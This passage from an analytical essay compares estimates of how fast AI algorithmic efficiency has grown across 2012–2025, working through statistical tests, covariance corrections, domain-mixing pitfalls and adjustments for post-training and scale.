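The NeurIPS interval for 2012 to 2023, 2 to 22 months, converts to 1.5x to 64x a year, which includes both the later estimate of 6x and MIRI's 60x. The interval in the March 2024 abstract, 5 to 14 months, converts to 1.8x to 5.3x a year. This just excludes 6x, but only because the lower end was rounded from 4.5 months to 5. The unrounded interval extends to 6.3x a year.

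Rounding matters even more in the NeurIPS version. Before rounding, the fast end is 1.7 months, or 133x a year instead of 64x. The abstract gives the interval's confidence level as 90%, but the main text of the NeurIPS paper and a later Epoch AI table give it as 95%. The 90% label is probably right, because the group's note gives a wider 95% interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months.

A rate inside an interval may still be hard to believe when compounded over several years. Two and a half years at 60x a year would reduce the compute needed about 28,000-fold, more than the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues' pooled estimate implies for the nine years from 2014 to 2023. In his article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho raises a similar problem with his own best guess of 10x a year. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two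 models' algorithms don't look that different. He suspects that better training data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the total, but isn't sure they explain enough of it.

Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.77 standard errors is already statistically significant at the 5% level. Intervals can also overlap because both studies are too imprecise to detect a change. Checking whether 6x falls inside the older interval treats 6x as exact, but its own range is 1x to 50x.

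### Testing the difference between two windows

A direct test uses the logarithms of the yearly factors. Let g be the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so that 6x a year gives g = 1.79. For two independent estimates:

z = (g2 − g1) / sqrt(SE1^2 + SE2^2)

SE1 and SE2 are the standard errors of the two growth rates. One can calculate each from a published interval by taking the logarithms of both ends and dividing the difference by 3.92 for a 95% interval or 3.29 for a 90% interval. The difference between the growth rates is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

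As an example, take the March 2024 estimate for 2012 to 2023 and the 6x estimate for 2023 to 2025. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- Both studies measure the same quantity. In fact, the earlier one measures pretraining loss and the later one benchmark scores, with some post-training included.
- The rate was constant within each window.
- The errors follow a bell curve on the log scale. The earlier interval is actually lopsided, extending 0.41 below the central estimate and 0.86 above it.
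- The range of 1x to 50x works as a 95% interval for the later estimate, although it combines the intervals from three families of models.
- The errors are independent. This is plausible, since the windows meet only in 2023 and the studies use different tests.

A halving time of 8.4 months gives g1 = 12 × ln 2 / 8.4 = 0.99. The ends of its interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, give 0.58 and 1.85, so SE1 = (1.85 − 0.58)/3.92 = 0.32. For the later estimate, g2 = 1.79, the ends are 0 and 3.91, and SE2 = 1.00. Then:

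z = (1.79 − 0.99) / sqrt(0.32^2 + 1.00^2) = 0.80 / 1.05 = 0.76

The difference is far from statistically significant, but the estimates are also too imprecise to show that nothing changed, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two yearly factors runs from about 0.3 to 17. With standard errors this large, the later estimate would have had to be about 21x a year for the test to detect a speedup.

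The result depends heavily on how Ho and colleagues estimated k, the capability gained from a given increase in compute. Keeping the earlier estimate fixed and changing only the later one gives:

| Method for 2023–2025 | Yearly factor | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from all models | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x | 0.0 |
| k from LLaMA 2 | 4x | 1x–10x | 0.6 |
| k from LLaMA | 5x | 2x–10x | 1.2 |
| k from LLaMA 3.1 | 20x | 7x–50x | 3.4 |
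| One regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x–40x | 3.6 |

All five rows use much the same models, but their results range from no difference between periods to a highly significant one. The high z values overstate the significance, because each interval is calculated as if its method were correct. An analyst who reported only the LLaMA 3.1 row could claim a clear acceleration, even though the other two families don't show one.

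### When two estimates share data

The formula for z assumes independent errors. If two estimates share models, compute figures or test scores, an error in the shared data affects both, and the standard error of the difference needs another term:

SE of the difference = sqrt(SE1^2 + SE2^2 − 2 × Cov(g1, g2))

The covariance, Cov(g1, g2), is positive when the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. Subtracting one estimate from the other partly cancels these shared errors, so leaving out a positive covariance makes a real difference look less certain than it is.

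METR's time horizon provides a numerical example of comparing growth across periods, although it measures capability, not efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR's doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). These correspond to log growth rates of 1.29 and 1.93 a year, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.20. Ignoring the covariance between the two estimates, the z-score for their difference is 2.8.

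But the longer window contains every model in the shorter one. If the scatter around the trend is the same throughout and is the only source of error, the covariance between the two estimates equals the square of the longer window's standard error, 0.11^2. The standard error of the difference then falls from 0.23 to 0.17, and z rises to 3.8. The comparison also understates the change in pace, because the average for 2019 to 2025 includes the faster years.

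The covariance can also be negative. When an analyst fits two straight lines that have to meet at a break, an error in the height of the meeting point makes one slope too steep and the other too shallow. The simple formula then makes the break look more certain than it is.

### A speedup that comes from mixing domains

One might try to estimate a rate for 2020 onwards by subtracting an early estimate from a long one. At a halving time of 8 months, the compute needed for a given loss halves 16.5 times in the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition gives 6 halvings in the first eight years. That leaves 10.5 halvings for the last three years, or 3.5 a year, which would mean the compute needed falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

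No study measured this 11x a year. It comes from assuming that language models improved at the pace of image recognition until 2020, and then assigning the whole shortfall to the last three years. Other early estimates lead to completely different conclusions:

| Rate assumed for the first eight years | Halving time (months) | Halvings in eight years | Halvings left | Implied rate for the last three years |
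|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, retrained models | 16 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 11x a year |
| Image recognition, statistical estimate | 9 | 10.7 | 5.8 | 3.8x a year |
| Translation | 6 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 1.1x a year |

With the rate for translation, the same subtraction shows progress almost stopping in 2020.

Subtraction also magnifies the uncertainty. If the image-recognition halving time is held at 16 months, the ends of the March 2024 interval leave between 3.4 and 20.4 halvings for the last three years. Even if the two domains had improved at the same pace, the implied rate would be anywhere from 2.2x to 111x a year.

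### Which way each correction moves the comparison

The apparent speedup is smaller when both estimates come from language tasks. The halving time falls from 16 months to 4.6 if we compare image recognition before 2020 with language models after 2023, but only from 6 months to 4.6 if we start from translation instead. The second comparison probably understates the speedup, because the translation figure ends with the arrival of the transformer. Rates can also vary widely within one field. A 2021 study by Florian Dorner, cited by Ho and colleagues, looked at reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots and found that the practice data needed for a given performance halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the target.

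The later estimates also depend on benchmarks that developers try to do well on, and correcting for that would lower the later rate. Anson Ho thinks this focus on benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent beyond the tests.

On the available evidence, separating pretraining from other training also narrows the gap. Epoch AI lists an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that early reasoning models gained roughly 10x in efficiency on science and mathematics benchmarks. At 6x a year, the total gain over two and a half years is 88x. Dividing that by a one-time gain of 10x leaves 8.8x, or 2.4x a year, slightly below the 2.7x for pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The 2.4x figure is close to a lower limit for the later period, because the 6x estimate probably includes only part of the 10x gain.

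One could instead add post-training gains to the estimate for the earlier period. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a single post-training technique is usually worth 5x to 30x. If developers adopted one technique worth 5x over the four years from 2020 to 2023, it would multiply the annual estimate by about 1.5, raising it from 2.7x to about 4x.

Fully counting post-training in both periods might widen the gap again. Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, covers all training compute and is higher than most of the estimates that mainly reflect pretraining. It is a personal judgement that he says might change from day to day.

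The later figure falls from 16x or 60x to 6x if it measures progress among the most capable models instead of catch-up progress. But the estimates of catch-up progress alone still show a speedup. From 2019 to 2023, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, GPT-2 or Gopher fell by 1.7x to 4.1x a year. For 2023 to 2025, Ho and colleagues found a median of 10x for bands of capability, and MIRI found 16x.

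These figures still compare text prediction with benchmark scores, and each line passes through only a few models. The absence of proprietary models from MIRI's study adds further doubt. In the comments on the study, Scher says he would usually expect this absence to make the estimate too low, but the example of OpenAI's o1 suggests it could make the estimate too high.

Holding scale fixed lowers the rates measured on leading models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the innovations of 2012 to 2023 could have improved efficiency by only about 20x at 10^16 FLOP (1.3x a year), compared with 155x at 10^18 FLOP (1.6x a year) and 3,360x at the growing scale of leading models (2.1x a year). This correction hardly affects the AlexNet experiments, which used small training runs throughout, but it lowers the later estimates, which come from very large runs.

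The size of the correction for 2023 to 2025 is unclear. Measuring at 10^16 FLOP instead of at the growing scale divides the yearly factor by 1.6, which would reduce 6x to 3.7x. However, most of that 1.6 comes from comparing transformers with LSTMs, and models from 2023 to 2025 are nearly all transformers.

One comparison avoids the problem by using two models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores far higher than GPT-3, from 2020, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Epoch AI estimates from this that efficiency grew 2x to 5x a year, though this is a single average across both periods.

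Two other corrections could make the speedup larger. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, as Kaplan's disclosure about Claude may imply, the later efficiency estimates are too low. If the bias that Whitfill describes inflated the estimate for 2012 to 2023, the true rate for that period is below 2.7x, though the bias could instead have lowered that estimate.

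### Evidence from one method applied to two periods

The most useful comparisons apply one method to both periods, because any constant error in the method then affects both rates. The table lists these comparisons, with measures of efficiency first, then capability, then loss.

| Series | Quantity | Dividing date | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Compute for a given loss | Start of 2020 | Slightly faster, not clearly different |
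| Gundlach and colleagues' experiments | Compute for a given loss, scale held fixed | 2019 | Slower: 1.8x a year, then 1.3x |
| NanoGPT speedrun, 2025–2026 | Training time | January 2026 | Unclear |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023–2025 | Capability | April 2024 | 1.95 times as fast |
| Epoch AI, METR's time horizon | Capability | October 2024 | 1.4 times as fast |
| OpenAI's models | Pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 7 times as fast |
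| Anthropic's models | Pretraining loss | April 2026 | About twice as fast |

The test by Ho and colleagues is the best of these tests of whether efficiency growth changed around 2020. It measures efficiency itself and uses the same equation and benchmarks before and after that date. Its main weakness is low statistical power.

The retraining experiments suggest that algorithmic efficiency grew more slowly after 2019. The 155x gain at 10^18 FLOP combines a gain of about 54x over the seven years to 2019 (1.8x a year) with one of about 2.85x afterwards (1.3x a year). However, the earlier period includes the introduction of the transformer, and the speedrun's average rate implies a gain larger than 2.85x for 2019 to 2023.

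Neither of these comparisons covers reasoning models. The speedrun covers recent years but involves no reinforcement learning, so no published series that includes reasoning training measures training efficiency by the same method both before and after September 2024.

The capability series do cross that date, and they consistently show that progress sped up. If compute grew at the same rate before and after the break, the change in efficiency growth on the log scale is (s2 − s1)/k, where s1 and s2 are the capability slopes before and after it. With Ho and colleagues' slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year, the yearly efficiency factor rises 5-fold if k is 0.20, 7-fold if it is 0.168 and 17-fold if it is 0.12. Uncertainty about k affects the size of this rise but not its direction. However, faster growth in compute could account for part or all of the speedup in capability.

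The loss records are weaker evidence about efficiency. Each tracks one company's results on one test, so it shows fairly clearly when a change happened, but not why.

Comparisons between different methods are weaker still. The least informative comparison is between 1.7x for image recognition and 60x for catch-up on language benchmarks, because the domain, the target and the treatment of leading models differ as well as the dates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead pools figures for images, text and prices, from windows that start as early as 2012 and end as late as 2025, into one rate of 2.5x a year with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate a long-run average, but it starts from the assumption that the periods don't differ.

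Anson Ho, who led two of the main studies in the comparison, writes in a note to his article for Epoch AI that he is unsure how fast progress was before the recent rise in post-training, and that progress may have sped up.
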